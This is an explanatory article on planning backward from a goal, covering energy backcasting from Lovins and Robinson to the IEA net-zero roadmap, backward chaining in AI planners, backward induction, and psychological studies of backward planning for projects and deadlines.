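# Planning backward from a goal: backcasting and backchaining in energy policy, projects and AI safety

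## What planning backward is and when it is easier than planning forward

Planning backward means describing a desired end state, then asking what must come before it, step by step, until you reach something a person can do now. Energy analysts call this backcasting. They describe a future they want, usually with a date, and work back to the policies or actions that could lead there. Computer scientists call it backward chaining, or backchaining. A program replaces a goal with the subgoals that would achieve it, and repeats this until it reaches a subgoal it can act on. Rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers later borrowed the computer scientists' word for careers, projects and research strategy. The opposite of backcasting is forecasting, which estimates what is likely to happen, usually from present conditions and trends. Forward chaining reverses backchaining by starting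 from what someone knows or can do now and following where it leads.

### Lovins's two paths

Backcasting in energy policy goes back to *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), an article published in *Foreign Affairs* three years after the 1973 oil embargo. Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, sketched two ways American energy use might develop over the next fifty years. The United States then used about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of energy a year, and most official projections put annual use at 130 to 170 quads by 2000.

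Lovins built his "hard path" by combining those projections, which came from federal agencies, Exxon and an electric industry institute, and extending the curves to 2025. It required large central plants, many of them making electricity, including 450 to 800 reactors by 2000 and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations, as well as at least 1,000 new coal mines. The "soft path" combined efficient energy use with renewable sources matched in size and type to each task, and with some cleaner ways of burning coal during the changeover.

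The soft path is a case of planning backward because Lovins began with what people would want energy for, such as comfortable rooms, light and moving vehicles. Planners at the time instead projected demand and then asked how to supply it. About 58 percent of American energy at the point of use went to heat and 38 percent to mechanical motion. Only about 8 percent of end use needed electricity for anything other than low-temperature heating and cooling. Power stations turn roughly two-thirds of their fuel's energy into waste heat, so a future system that delivered heat directly could operate with far fewer of them. Careful efficiency work might bring the 8 percent down to 5, and Lovins thought existing dams, plus electricity made as a by-product of industrial steam, could probably cover that.

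He then worked back from this end point to the decades in between. Solar heating and plant-based fuels would take time to spread, so he proposed supplying clean heat in the meantime with small, efficient coal burners and neighbourhood hot-water networks, whose tanks solar collectors could heat later. Finally, he reached the choices open in 1976, between roof insulation and Arctic gas, and between efficient cars and offshore oil. Lovins argued that these choices could not wait, because money and years spent on one path would make the other harder to take. His chart, he wrote, "works backward from a strategic goal" and reveals a path "invisible to anyone working forward in time", though he called its proportions only illustrative.

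### The check against 2025

Both charts end in 2025. The hard path's curve matches the official projections in 2000 and, as Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* describes it, keeps rising steadily, so it ends well above 130 quads. The soft path's curve is at about 95 quads in 2000 and then declines gradually, so it ends below 95. The official count for 2025 is 95.5 quads, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). Actual use was therefore far below the hard path and above the soft one, at about the level the soft path had shown for 2000.

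Fossil fuels supplied 79.4 of the 95.5 quads, or 83 percent, whereas Lovins's chart shows soft technologies meeting virtually all needs by 2025. Renewables supplied 8.8 quads, including about 3 from wind and solar.

Read as a prediction, the soft path was very accurate on total energy use in 2000 but poor on supply. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of old forecasts with the outcome and found that actual use in 2000 was at the bottom of the forecast range. Almost no forecaster in the 1970s had thought such a low figure plausible, and Lovins was the exception. They also noticed that his curve showed energy use falling when it met the actual figure, whereas actual use grew by 1.7 percent a year through the 1990s. Such a match can be partly luck. Craig and colleagues describe a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future that got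 1980 about right because energy use grew faster than projected in the 1960s, and then growth slowed sharply after the oil embargo.

In *A trip down the soft energy path*, a review forty years on, Lovins calls his original article "explicitly not a forecast". It claimed that renewables could grow at the rate it described if the government supported them aggressively. By his count, they met largely hostile federal policy for 32 of the 40 years, and they took off roughly 35 years late. If the support never came, the outcome can't refute the claim, but any planner whose plan nobody followed can make that defence, and Lovins is judging his own work. Some parts of the plan can still be tested. He concedes that he wrongly took natural gas to be scarce, which distorted his whole account of the transition. The soft path also implied that energy use per dollar of GDP could fall by 72 percent in 50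 years, which at a steady rate means about 64 percent in 40. The actual fall over those 40 years was 56 percent, so he was too optimistic, though much closer than the forecasters who expected demand to double.

Another reason not to score a backcast on its numbers is that people may act on it. Craig and colleagues point out that a warning can lead to the changes that make it false, in which case it has succeeded even though its numbers were wrong. It makes more sense to ask whether the steps would have led to the end point if people had taken them, and whether the plan offered a real option to those who could choose it. Some evidence on influence comes from a survey, reproduced by Craig and colleagues, in which close to 200 energy experts graded the big energy studies of the 1970s. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for quality, the lowest mark available, and those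 who favoured conservation gave him an A minus. For influence, the first group gave him an A and the second an A minus.

A backcast needs more than a goal and a date. In 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was meant to end American oil imports by 1980. According to Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, the published graph showed imports falling neatly to zero but had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

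### Robinson's definition and his complaint about forecasts

John B. Robinson, working in Canada, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). The analyst sets policy goals and then determines how they could be met. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, trace the term to this article and note that Robinson credited Lovins's "backwards-looking analysis" for the idea. Robinson turned the idea into a sequence of steps, which he expanded in 1990.

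Robinson objected to energy policy that starts from a forecast of demand. Such forecasts had a poor record. According to *Energy in Retrospect*, most forecasters in the early 1970s expected the United States to use around 115 quads in 1985, but EIA's figure for that year is 74.3. The more basic problem, which better models would not have fixed, is that a demand forecast takes as given what policy might change. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) summarises Robinson's view that deliberate choices can create a desirable future even if past and present conditions make a different one more likely. A forecast can also help to make itself come true. Utilities that build power stations to meet expected demand have a strong reason to sell the output, and Lovins complained in 1976 of rate structures that encouraged consumption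 by rewarding heavy users.

*The Road Not Yet Taken* (2026), from RMI, the energy institute that Lovins co-founded, continues the argument. It objects that projections of data centres' electricity demand typically treat that demand as fixed, when better cooling and flexible timing of computing could reduce its peaks.

Backcasting often involves less backward planning than its name suggests. Wilson and colleagues remark that some analysts who use backcasting work out the path from the future to the present, while others outline it from the present with the end point in mind. In a computer program, the direction of planning is unambiguous.

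### Backward chaining as an algorithm

The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an action that reduces that type of difference. If something prevented the action, the program made removing that obstacle its new goal and repeated the process.

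STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 to plan for a robot called Shakey, put actions into a form that makes the backward step almost clerical. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. Suppose a planner wants a set of conditions G to hold, and action A makes at least one of them true and none of them false. Then just before A, the following must hold:

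G′ = (G − what A makes true) ∪ what A requires

Researchers call this goal regression. For example, someone in a kitchen wants their bicycle outside, but it is in a locked shed and the key is in a kitchen drawer.

| What must hold | Action that supplies part of it | What the action requires |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle outside | wheel it out | at the shed, shed open |
| at the shed, shed open | unlock the shed | at the shed, key in hand |
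| at the shed, key in hand | walk to the shed | in the kitchen |
| in the kitchen, key in hand | take the key from the drawer | in the kitchen |
| in the kitchen | none, since this is already true | |

The chain stops at the last row because that condition already holds. Read from bottom to top, the table gives the plan, which starts with taking the key. At the third row, the planner could instead have supplied the key first and the walk second, working backward. It would then have needed to be at the shed and in the kitchen at the same time, which is impossible, so it would have gone back and tried the other order. Backward search can therefore reach dead ends, just as forward search can. The forward equivalent of this one is walking down the garden and finding that the key is still in the house.

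Logical proofs can also be built backward from the conclusion. In Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, a programmer writes rules of the form "A if B and C". To determine whether A is true, the system finds a rule that concludes A, then tries to prove B and C in the same way, continuing until it reaches stated facts. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the same decade, used several hundred rules to diagnose bacterial infections. It started with the question of whether the patient had an infection that needed treatment and worked back to laboratory results and questions for the doctor. A forward-chaining program would have started with all the facts in the patient's file and drawn whatever conclusions followed, whether or not they were useful.

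### What the direction does to the cost

The branching factor of a search is the number of options at each step. If the branching factor is b and the solution is d steps away, a search that tries everything checks b^d paths. With ten options at each of six steps, that is 10^6, or 1,000,000 paths. Suppose that in the same problem only three actions could have produced any given condition. A search backward from the goal would then check 3^6, or 729 paths.

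The person in the kitchen could do many things next, such as opening the fridge or going back to bed, and nearly all of them are unrelated to bicycles. Very few actions open a locked shed, so planning backward from that step leaves fewer options to consider.

A search can also run from both ends and stop when the two halves meet. With ten options each way, each half covers three steps and checks 1,000 paths, for a total of about 2,000 instead of a million. If the backward direction has only three options, searching two steps forward and four back takes only 100 + 81 = 181 paths. To search this way, the program must have a definite goal state to start from, be able to compute which states could have preceded a given one, and keep one half of the search in memory so that it can recognise when the halves meet.

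A planner should search in the direction that offers fewer options at each step, and from both ends when the start and the goal are both definite. Backward search suits a specific goal that few actions can bring about, while forward search suits a definite starting position from which many different outcomes would be acceptable. When every step is reversible, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, there are about the same number of options at each step in either direction, so the choice of direction doesn't by itself make the search easier.

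Chess has a clear goal, but planning backward from it is impractical for most of the game. Checkmate can occur in an astronomical number of positions, each reachable from many earlier ones, and almost none of them connect to the current position. The opponent also chooses half the moves, so a plan worked out backward from mate has to work against every reply. Chess programs therefore search forward from the current position and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The exception is endgames with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. These have few enough positions for a computer to start from every checkmate and work back through all of them, and programmers have used this method to build complete tables of perfect play.

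### Backward induction

Backward induction, a procedure in game theory, has a similar name but a different purpose. The analyst starts at the last decision in a game, works out what the player there would choose, replaces that decision with its result, and moves to the decision before it.

Say Ann moves first. She can stop the game, taking $2 and leaving Ben nothing, or pass. If she passes, Ben can stop, taking $4 and leaving her $1, or pass, in which case each gets $3. Ben would rather have $4 than $3, so he would stop. Ann foresees this and prefers $2 to $1, so she stops at once, even though both would have got more if they had both passed.

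A backward chainer would start with the outcome in which both get $3 and work out that Ann must pass, then Ben. Those steps would lead to the outcome, but the plan fails because Ben has no reason to pass. Backward induction starts from every possible ending, wanted or not, and calculates what self-interested players would do. It has to value every branch of the tree, so it offers no shortcut. Someone who plans backward through other people's decisions also needs some of this reasoning, or the plan will include steps that nobody has a motive to take.

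### Which way people plan

Six experiments reported in the journal Nature Human Behaviour tested whether people choose the direction that takes less effort. The researchers' summary, *Why people predict backward or forward*, starts with a paper maze that has many dead ends and one route to the exit. Tracing back from the exit avoids the dead ends that someone starting at the entrance would run into. The experiments used emojis instead of a maze. Participants learned over many trials which emoji tended to lead to which. The experimenters then told them that certain emojis carried large rewards and asked them to pick the actions most likely to get there, without any feedback. When possible later events outnumbered earlier ones, so that paths fanned out, participants predicted backward from the goal. When the experimenters reversed the structure so that paths converged, participants switched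 to predicting forward. The pattern held in versions where reaching the goal took two actions.

Backward prediction is skewed by how often a person has started from each place, and the researchers used this flaw to tell the two directions apart. Suppose someone has reached the goal on 40 of 80 starts from A and 15 of 20 starts from B. B is the better choice, with a success rate of 75 percent against 50 for A. But 40 of the 55 successes started from A, so A looks better to someone working backward from the goal. The summary calls this a base-rate bias. Anyone who plans a career by asking what successful people did first can make the same mistake, because a common starting point will turn up often among the successes even when it is a poor one.

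In 1980 Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reported in Science that novices solve textbook physics problems by working backward from the unknown quantity, while experts work forward from the given numbers. For example, to find how far a car travels in 5 seconds if it accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, a novice picks an equation with distance in it, sees that it needs the average speed, looks for an equation for that, finds that it needs the final speed, and so on back to the given numbers. An expert uses the given numbers to calculate the final speed (10 metres per second), then the average speed (5) and then the distance (25 metres).

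The branching factor explains much of why novices work backward and experts work forward. A novice sees a page of equations, any of which might apply, and has only the unknown quantity to help choose between them. An expert recognises the type of problem and knows which step comes next, so working forward involves few branches and no stack of unfinished subgoals to remember. That advantage depends on having solved many problems of the same type.

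## Setting a public target and working back to policy

In *Futures under glass* (1990), subtitled "A recipe for people who hate to predict", Robinson expanded backcasting into a procedure for studies that look 20 to 100 years ahead. It has six steps:

1. Determine the objectives. The analysts decide what the study is for, which place and period it covers, and how many futures to describe.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. A general aim, such as a safer climate, becomes a number with a date.
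3. Describe the present system, including its flows of energy and materials.
4. Specify the outside variables. These are things that the policy in question can't control, such as population growth or the world oil price.
5. Construct the scenarios, meaning the future end states and the paths that lead to them.
6. Analyse the impacts. If a scenario breaks a physical limit or does serious harm, the analysts go back and change it.

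Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not to produce a blueprint. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Quist (2007) points out that the procedure leaves open who chooses the goals. Quist also found that the backward step is the least developed part of backcasting methods in general.

### The Tyndall scenarios

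In the early 2000s the UK government adopted a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent by 2050. Two earlier sets of British scenarios had started from a similar end point, but neither fully described how to get there. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a climate research institute, tried to fill that gap using a version of Robinson's steps.

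The team drafted eight scenarios for Britain's energy system in 2050. Energy use ranged from 90 to 330 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year, compared with about 170 million at the time. In every scenario, emissions had to fall to about 65 million tonnes of carbon, from 165 million in 2002. The researchers entered demand for 15 sectors in a spreadsheet, matched fuels to it, and adjusted the figures until total emissions met that limit. They also counted emissions from international flights and shipping, which the official target left out. Government analysts had estimated that international flights would emit 14 to 21 million tonnes of carbon by 2050, between a fifth and a third of the total allowed.

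After 20 invited specialists reviewed the drafts, the researchers kept four. At a second workshop, 20 people, mostly from organisations that carry out energy policy, worked back from 2050. They listed what would have to be true in 2030 and 2015, then the changes in technology and behaviour that would make it true, and finally the policies that would bring about those changes. To reach the future with the lowest energy use, they planned more public transport and a hydrogen supply for vehicles. The future with the highest energy use needed many nuclear plants, and therefore sites, licences and new reactor designs. One day was not enough to finish, so the researchers worked out the remaining pathways themselves.

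### Which problems suit backcasting

Backcasting takes a lot of work, and many policy questions don't need it. In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued that it is most useful when a problem is complex and persistent, needs major change, and is partly caused by the dominant trends. It also helps if markets ignore some of the costs and the time horizon is long enough to develop real alternatives. Climate change meets all these conditions, but deciding how many school places a city needs in three years meets almost none of them, and the city would do better to estimate demand from the number of young children living there.

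Dreborg also thought that people's sense of what is reasonable can prevent change, because it comes from the trends they are used to. A description of a different future may lead them to consider options they would otherwise dismiss. Höjer and Mattsson, two other Swedish researchers whose work Quist reviews, recommend making a forecast first and comparing it with the target. If present trends are likely to reach the target, there is no need to plan backward.

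### What the end point should contain

The Tyndall researchers used detailed pictures of 2050. The Natural Step, an organisation that the Swedish cancer scientist Karl-Henrik Robèrt founded in 1989, instead uses four conditions that any sustainable society would have to meet. Substances from the earth's crust, such as metals and fossil carbon, must not keep building up in nature, and neither must manufactured substances. People must not keep degrading nature physically, for example by clearing forests faster than they regrow. Everyone must be able to meet their needs. A company compares its present activities with these conditions, asks its employees to imagine how it could operate within them, and develops a strategy for getting there. Ikea, the carpet maker Interface and Scandic hotels have done this.

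Principles are easier to agree on than a detailed picture of the future, and they last longer. A carpet maker can accept that synthetic fibres must stop accumulating in the environment before anyone knows whether recycled nylon or wool will be cheaper. But the principles include no dates or quantities, so a government could not use them alone to decide how many power stations to build by 2030.

With a detailed picture, analysts can estimate costs and check that the parts fit together, for example, that there is enough land to grow the biofuel for lorries and aircraft. But they have to guess which technologies will succeed. In two of the four final Tyndall scenarios, participants worked back from a transport system that used hydrogen, but batteries have since become the main alternative to petrol in cars.

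### Who should choose it

Experts working alone can produce a consistent end point quickly and are less likely to choose one that is physically impossible. The argument for involving other people is that they will have to carry out the plan, and they know things about their own industries and regions that the experts don't.

The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, which began in 1993, brought companies, ministries, research institutes and public interest groups into its studies. It aimed to meet people's needs 40 to 50 years ahead with a twentieth of the environmental burden per unit of consumption. That is the reduction required if population doubles, wealth per person grows fivefold and the total burden has to halve (2 × 5 × 2 = 20). Robinson's steps end with analysis, but the Dutch procedure went on to cooperation agreements and a research agenda. Most participants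 had no say in the twentyfold goal, because senior people in the ministries and some leading companies had approved it before the studies began.

The Tyndall team had less money and involved outsiders only at certain points. It invited different experts to each workshop, and nobody attended all three. Participants at the last workshop were supposed to score the finished scenarios, but many wanted to argue about their content. Mander and colleagues attributed this to a lack of ownership.

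### Electric cars in the net-zero roadmap

The best-known recent backcast is *Net Zero by 2050*, a roadmap that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation that advises governments on energy, published in 2021. Its end point was a world energy system with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, and an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C without ever exceeding it. The IEA worked out more than 400 milestones along the way. Those for cars form a fairly simple chain:

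| Year | What must hold | Why it must hold by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Almost no petrol or diesel cars on the road | The energy system has to reach net zero |
| 2035 | No sales of new petrol or diesel cars | Many cars last 15 years or more, so later ones would still be running in 2050 |
| 2030 | Electric cars at 60 percent of sales, with 40 million public charging points and 6,600 gigawatt-hours of batteries made a year | Factories and charging networks have to grow before all buyers can switch |
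| 2020 | Starting point: about 5 percent of sales, 1 million charging points and 160 gigawatt-hours | |

The chain also branches, because an electric car charged with coal power still causes emissions. The IEA therefore required net-zero electricity in advanced economies by 2035 and worldwide by 2040.

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) puts electric cars at more than 25 percent of new car sales this year. Whether that is on schedule depends on the path assumed from 5 percent in 2020 to the milestone of 60 percent in 2030. A straight line would give 38 percent in 2026, while growth by the same proportion every year would give 22 percent. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first and then quickly, so the present share is compatible with the 2030 milestone. But the share has risen by about 3 percentage points a year since 2020, and it would now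 have to rise by almost 9 a year to reach the milestone. Public charging is further behind, with just over 5 million points at the end of 2024.

Cars are one of the more successful sectors. Clean electricity met only about 40 percent of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reports that fast-improving clean technologies have grown much faster than in the IEA scenarios based on existing or announced policies, but that overall progress has been too slow for the IEA's net-zero scenario.

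Individual countries can also plan backward. In the Deep Decarbonization Pathways Project, which began in 2013, research teams from 16 countries worked out how their own country could make deep emissions cuts by 2050, consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. National teams know their own power stations and politics better than a global modeller, but someone still has to check that the national plans together stay within the global limit.

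### How the 1.5°C end point changed

The 2021 roadmap required energy emissions to fall by almost 40 percent between 2020 and 2030. They rose instead, passing 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have released, so each year that emissions are above the roadmap's path means steeper cuts later, more carbon dioxide removal, or a higher temperature.

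The IEA has kept 2050 as the date for net zero but allowed for more warming. In its 2025 outlook, warming in the net-zero scenario peaks at about 1.65°C around 2050, then declines slowly, largely because of active carbon removal. The scenario still requires demanding near-term steps, including a nearly fourfold increase in the world's renewable capacity by 2035 (IEA, *Acting now to limit overshoot*). Beer (2025), in *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*, reports that the agency kept the scenario despite intense pressure from the Trump administration, but added another with much higher fossil fuel use.

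The 2026 outlook, published in November, also keeps the scenario, with the same name and net-zero date as in 2021, but 1.5°C is no longer a ceiling. As Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes it, the scenario still works backward from a limit of 1.5°C in 2100, but warming first reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades. On its present course, the world would warm by at least 2.4°C this century.

*The World Will Exceed the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C Goal* (Resources for the Future, April 2026) calls keeping below 1.5°C until 2050 "no longer plausible". It calculates that emissions in the IEA's scenario fall by an average of 13.4 percent a year, whereas the largest fall this century was 5 percent, during the 2020 pandemic. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because a percentage rate becomes very large as emissions approach zero. But even a straight-line fall from 38 billion tonnes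 in 2024 to zero in 2050 means cutting about 1.5 billion tonnes, or 4 percent of the 2024 level, every year for 26 years, and each of those cuts would be close to the size of the 2020 fall.

### What happened after the Dutch studies

Most evaluations of backcasting look at the workshops or the years just after them. Quist returned to three Dutch studies five to ten years later. In 2004 and 2005 he interviewed participants and others, and used documents to trace which later projects, organisations and funding were connected to each study. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011), a journal article, addresses the same question.

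One study in the Sustainable Technology Development programme looked at meat substitutes. Its goal was for new protein foods to replace 40 percent of meat by 2040, according to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007). The study led to a research programme with about €1.5 million in outside funding, and companies spent another €5 to 10 million on product development and supply chains. The dairy company Campina brought a meat substitute to market. But the agriculture ministry stopped its support, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

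Another study from the programme looked at combining farming with nature, recreation and water management. A follow-up project around the town of Winterswijk drew €5 to 10 million and 50 to 100 organisations and other participants. Several other regions repeated the exercise, and the province, the water board and the water company changed some of their practices, but European farm-market policies worked against the approach.

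The remaining study, on household food, came from a separate international project. Its participants proposed further work, but funders rejected the proposals and the new partnerships ended.

Even the two studies with substantial results had only produced what Quist calls niches, small areas of activity that might or might not grow into the intended change. It is also hard to tell how much the backcasting contributed. The two successful studies each had about €2 million, compared with €200,000 for the household study. Senior officials and managers also protected them, and enthusiasts promoted the vision. They had a single end point instead of three and focused more on putting the results into practice. With three cases and this many differences, Quist could not rank the causes. All three studies followed the basic steps of backcasting, so the steps themselves can't explain the difference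 in results.

There was no comparison group either, so nobody knows what the same money and official backing would have achieved with an ordinary research programme. Sales of vegetarian food were rising anyway, and foreign food companies were investing in meat substitutes for their own reasons. Quist was also evaluating his own work, as he had been employed on the meat project and had conducted the household study. He nevertheless reported that the household study had achieved the least.

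### Objections and replies

A goal reflects the values of the people who chose it, but detailed modelling can make it look like a technical finding. Britain's 60 percent target, for example, rested on the idea that emissions per person should gradually become equal across countries, which is a view about fairness. Mander and colleagues reply that everyone who builds scenarios, including forecasters, brings values to them. A backcaster at least states the goal openly, so others can dispute it.

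That is a good reply only if people have a real chance to dispute the goal. In the Tyndall workshops, participants could criticise the scenarios but not the target. More influence might not have made the plan more effective, since the Dutch household study gave its participants the most influence over content and had the least effect. Quist suggests that participation may have to be justified partly on democratic grounds, whether or not it improves the results.

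Another objection is that a physically possible path can be politically impossible. People tell pollsters that they support renewable energy and then oppose a wind farm near their home. The British government planned a large expansion of air travel alongside its carbon cuts. Defenders of backcasting answer that finding such conflicts is part of its purpose, and that a path may look impossible today only because of current policies. This is reasonable when the obstacle is a law or subsidy that a government could change, but less convincing when a step depends on people who would lose by it. The Dutch meat study needed help from a ministry that also looked after livestock farming, and a planner who had asked about the ministry's motives might have foreseen the problem.

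Dave Snowden, a management consultant who studies decisions in complex situations, criticizes the method on more basic grounds. In *Backcasting* (2012) he writes that defining an ideal end state and trying to close the gap assumes, as forecasting does, that planners can tell what will cause what. He argues elsewhere that people often understand causes in complex systems only afterwards, so they should start from the present with small experiments and expand the ones that work. A fixed end point could keep them on a path after the reasons for it are gone. Snowden is less critical of backcasting in energy policy, because engineers can establish whether the steps are feasible even when the politics is uncertain.

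Planners can revise the end point. Britain raised its emissions-reduction target to 80 percent in 2008 and to net zero in 2019, and the homes it had insulated under the old target still counted towards the new ones. Planners can also check a backward path against a forecast. The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues worked back from 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035, forecast forward from 2035 to 2060, and compared the two versions of 2060 for plausibility.

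A more cautious approach is to keep several end points open, but the limited Dutch evidence suggests that a single vision is more likely to last. The two studies that led to further work each developed one vision, and participants in both later adapted the details to their own interests while keeping the central idea. The household study developed three visions, and none lasted.

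## Planning a project, decision or career from its end

People who plan their own projects and careers usually choose the goal and carry out the steps themselves, so they avoid some of the politics that held back the Dutch studies. Their plans are also short enough for psychologists to compare backward and forward planning in experiments, which would be very hard to do with a national energy policy.

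### Duke's exercise and Amazon's press release

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, describes an exercise for individuals in *How to Decide* (2020). The planner picks a goal and a date, imagines having succeeded by then, and lists the reasons, then does the same for failure. In both lists they separate their own decisions from luck, meaning anything outside their control. Then they revise the plan. Duke calls the success exercise backcasting. The failure exercise is a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein recommended to project teams in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

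Suppose an accountant wants to be teaching maths in two years. The plan might succeed because the accountant saved six months' pay before training, or fail because the accountant put off applying until the course was full. Both are decisions, so the accountant can set up a monthly transfer and put the application date in the calendar. A hiring freeze at local schools would be bad luck. The accountant can't prevent it but can look for schools further away.

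Duke separates decisions from luck because results are a poor guide to how well someone decided. She told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that the winner of a chess game made better decisions than the loser, but in poker the worst hand can win. She defends imagining failure by comparing it to using a navigation app that warns of accidents and closures. A paper map can help a driver reach the same destination, but every road on it looks clear.

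At Amazon, a team that wants to build something new first writes the press release for its launch. The release explains in about a page what the product does for customers and why they would want it. The team adds answers to questions that customers and managers are likely to ask, such as what the product will cost and which technical problems remain. Managers criticise the document and the team rewrites it, often many times, before anyone starts building. If the team can't make the product sound worth buying, it learns this after writing only a few pages. Amazon's success doesn't show that the method works, because its Fire Phone went through the same process and Amazon stopped selling it about a year after its launch in 2014.

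### Theories of change

Richard Elmore, an American education researcher, proposed backward mapping for public policy in 1979. He started with the behaviour that a policy needs to change and worked up, whereas policy analysts usually started with what legislators wanted and worked down through the agencies. At each level, Elmore asked what the organisation could do to change the behaviour and what resources it would need. For example, seven-year-olds may read badly because teachers have no time to listen to each child. The school could change its timetable and the district could pay for assistants, but a new national reading test wouldn't give teachers more time.

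People who evaluate social programmes use a similar tool called a theory of change, an explicit account of the steps by which an action should lead to a goal. The theory behind a welding course might be that unemployed people attend, learn to weld, find jobs and earn more. If their earnings don't rise, evaluators can check each step. Perhaps the students learned to weld but no local employer was hiring, in which case better teaching won't help.

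The idea reached rationalists and effective altruists through Aaron Swartz, a programmer and political activist. Swartz, in *Theory of Change*, a blog post from 2010, imagines someone who wants a smaller American defence budget. Most people would start with what they already know how to do, so a blogger would write a post and an academic would publish a paper. Swartz calls this a theory of action. He works backward instead:

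- Congress has to pass a smaller budget, and the president has to sign it.
- Politicians therefore need a motive, such as their own beliefs, re-election or pressure from colleagues.
- To appeal to their beliefs, a campaigner needs someone they trust. A stranger who stopped Nancy Pelosi in a hallway would get a smile and a nod.
- The campaigner must then find out whom politicians trust, and what would persuade those people.

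This chain avoids a common fault in backward plans because Swartz asks at each step why the other person would cooperate. But he stops before reaching anything the campaigner could do that day, and admits that getting there could take a long time.

His other example is less convincing. He wanted to write a bestseller, so he asked what makes people buy a book and looked at what bestsellers offer, such as entertainment, escape and self-improvement. Plenty of books that sell badly offer the same things, so this is the base-rate bias again. Seth Finkelstein objected in the comments that someone can work all the way back from a goal and find that nobody knows how to achieve it, or that trying is very risky, but that would still be worth knowing before writing the book.

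*Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, applies the argument to careers. Its author knows many people who want to improve the world and who choose the job that sounds most helpful from those they were already considering, without ever asking what would have to happen for the world to improve. A reply uses Swartz's own career as a counterexample. He believed in good public conversation and worked on tools for it, including RSS, a format that lets readers follow many websites at once. Such tools have effects nobody can foresee, so he could reasonably expect them to help without knowing every step.

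### Predicting when a task will finish

People often expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. One cause is that people base their predictions on plans, which tend to describe everything going well. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested whether reversing the order of the plan would help.

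In four experiments, people were randomly assigned to plan backward from a deadline, forward from the present, or in no specified direction. In the first, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, forward planners 43 minutes, and those given no direction 45 minutes. Backward planners also predicted finishing closer to the deadline when the task was an imaginary 12-page paper or one of the students' own projects. Only the fourth experiment checked when people actually finished, so the first three can't show whether the later predictions were more accurate.

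For that experiment, the researchers recruited 187 people online who had a project to complete within two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing an essay. Two weeks later, 125 of them reported that they had finished.

| Average days before the deadline | Backward | Forward | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Actual finish | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Overestimate | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

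Forward planners finished almost two days later than they had predicted, while backward planners' predictions were almost exactly right on average. The gap between predicted and actual finishing times was significantly smaller for backward planners than for the other two groups.

Wiese and colleagues conclude that planning backward improved people's predictions but not their finishing times. Among all 187 people, backward planners predicted significantly later finishes. Among the 125 who finished, neither predicted nor actual times differed significantly between the groups, but slightly more than half of the improvement in accuracy came from backward planners finishing earlier, by about three-quarters of a day. That difference may be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether planning backward also helps people finish sooner.

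The table omits 62 people who had not finished or did not reply, so the real delays were probably longer. Large errors in both directions can also average out to nearly zero. Across the three groups, someone who predicted finishing a day earlier than another person finished only about 0.3 days earlier.

Planning backward may help by bringing obstacles to mind. In the first experiment, backward planners listed more steps and thought problems were more likely, but later experiments did not consistently find this. Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to their starting point, which for backward planners is the deadline. The researchers doubt that anchoring explains the whole effect, because participants wrote out a full plan before making a prediction. If anchoring explains most of the effect, planning backward would make predictions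 worse for people who normally finish well ahead of time.

Anyone who has done similar tasks before can check how long those took. Wiese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doing so removed the bias, but they did not compare this method with planning backward. Checking past tasks is less useful to someone writing a first book or changing career.

### Motivation and performance

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) reported in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* that students who planned backward were more motivated, more confident of reaching their goal and less worried about time. The research included five studies with about 300 students in total, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. In one study, students planned their revision for a real final exam, and those who planned backward got higher marks, one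 of the researchers writes in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference*.

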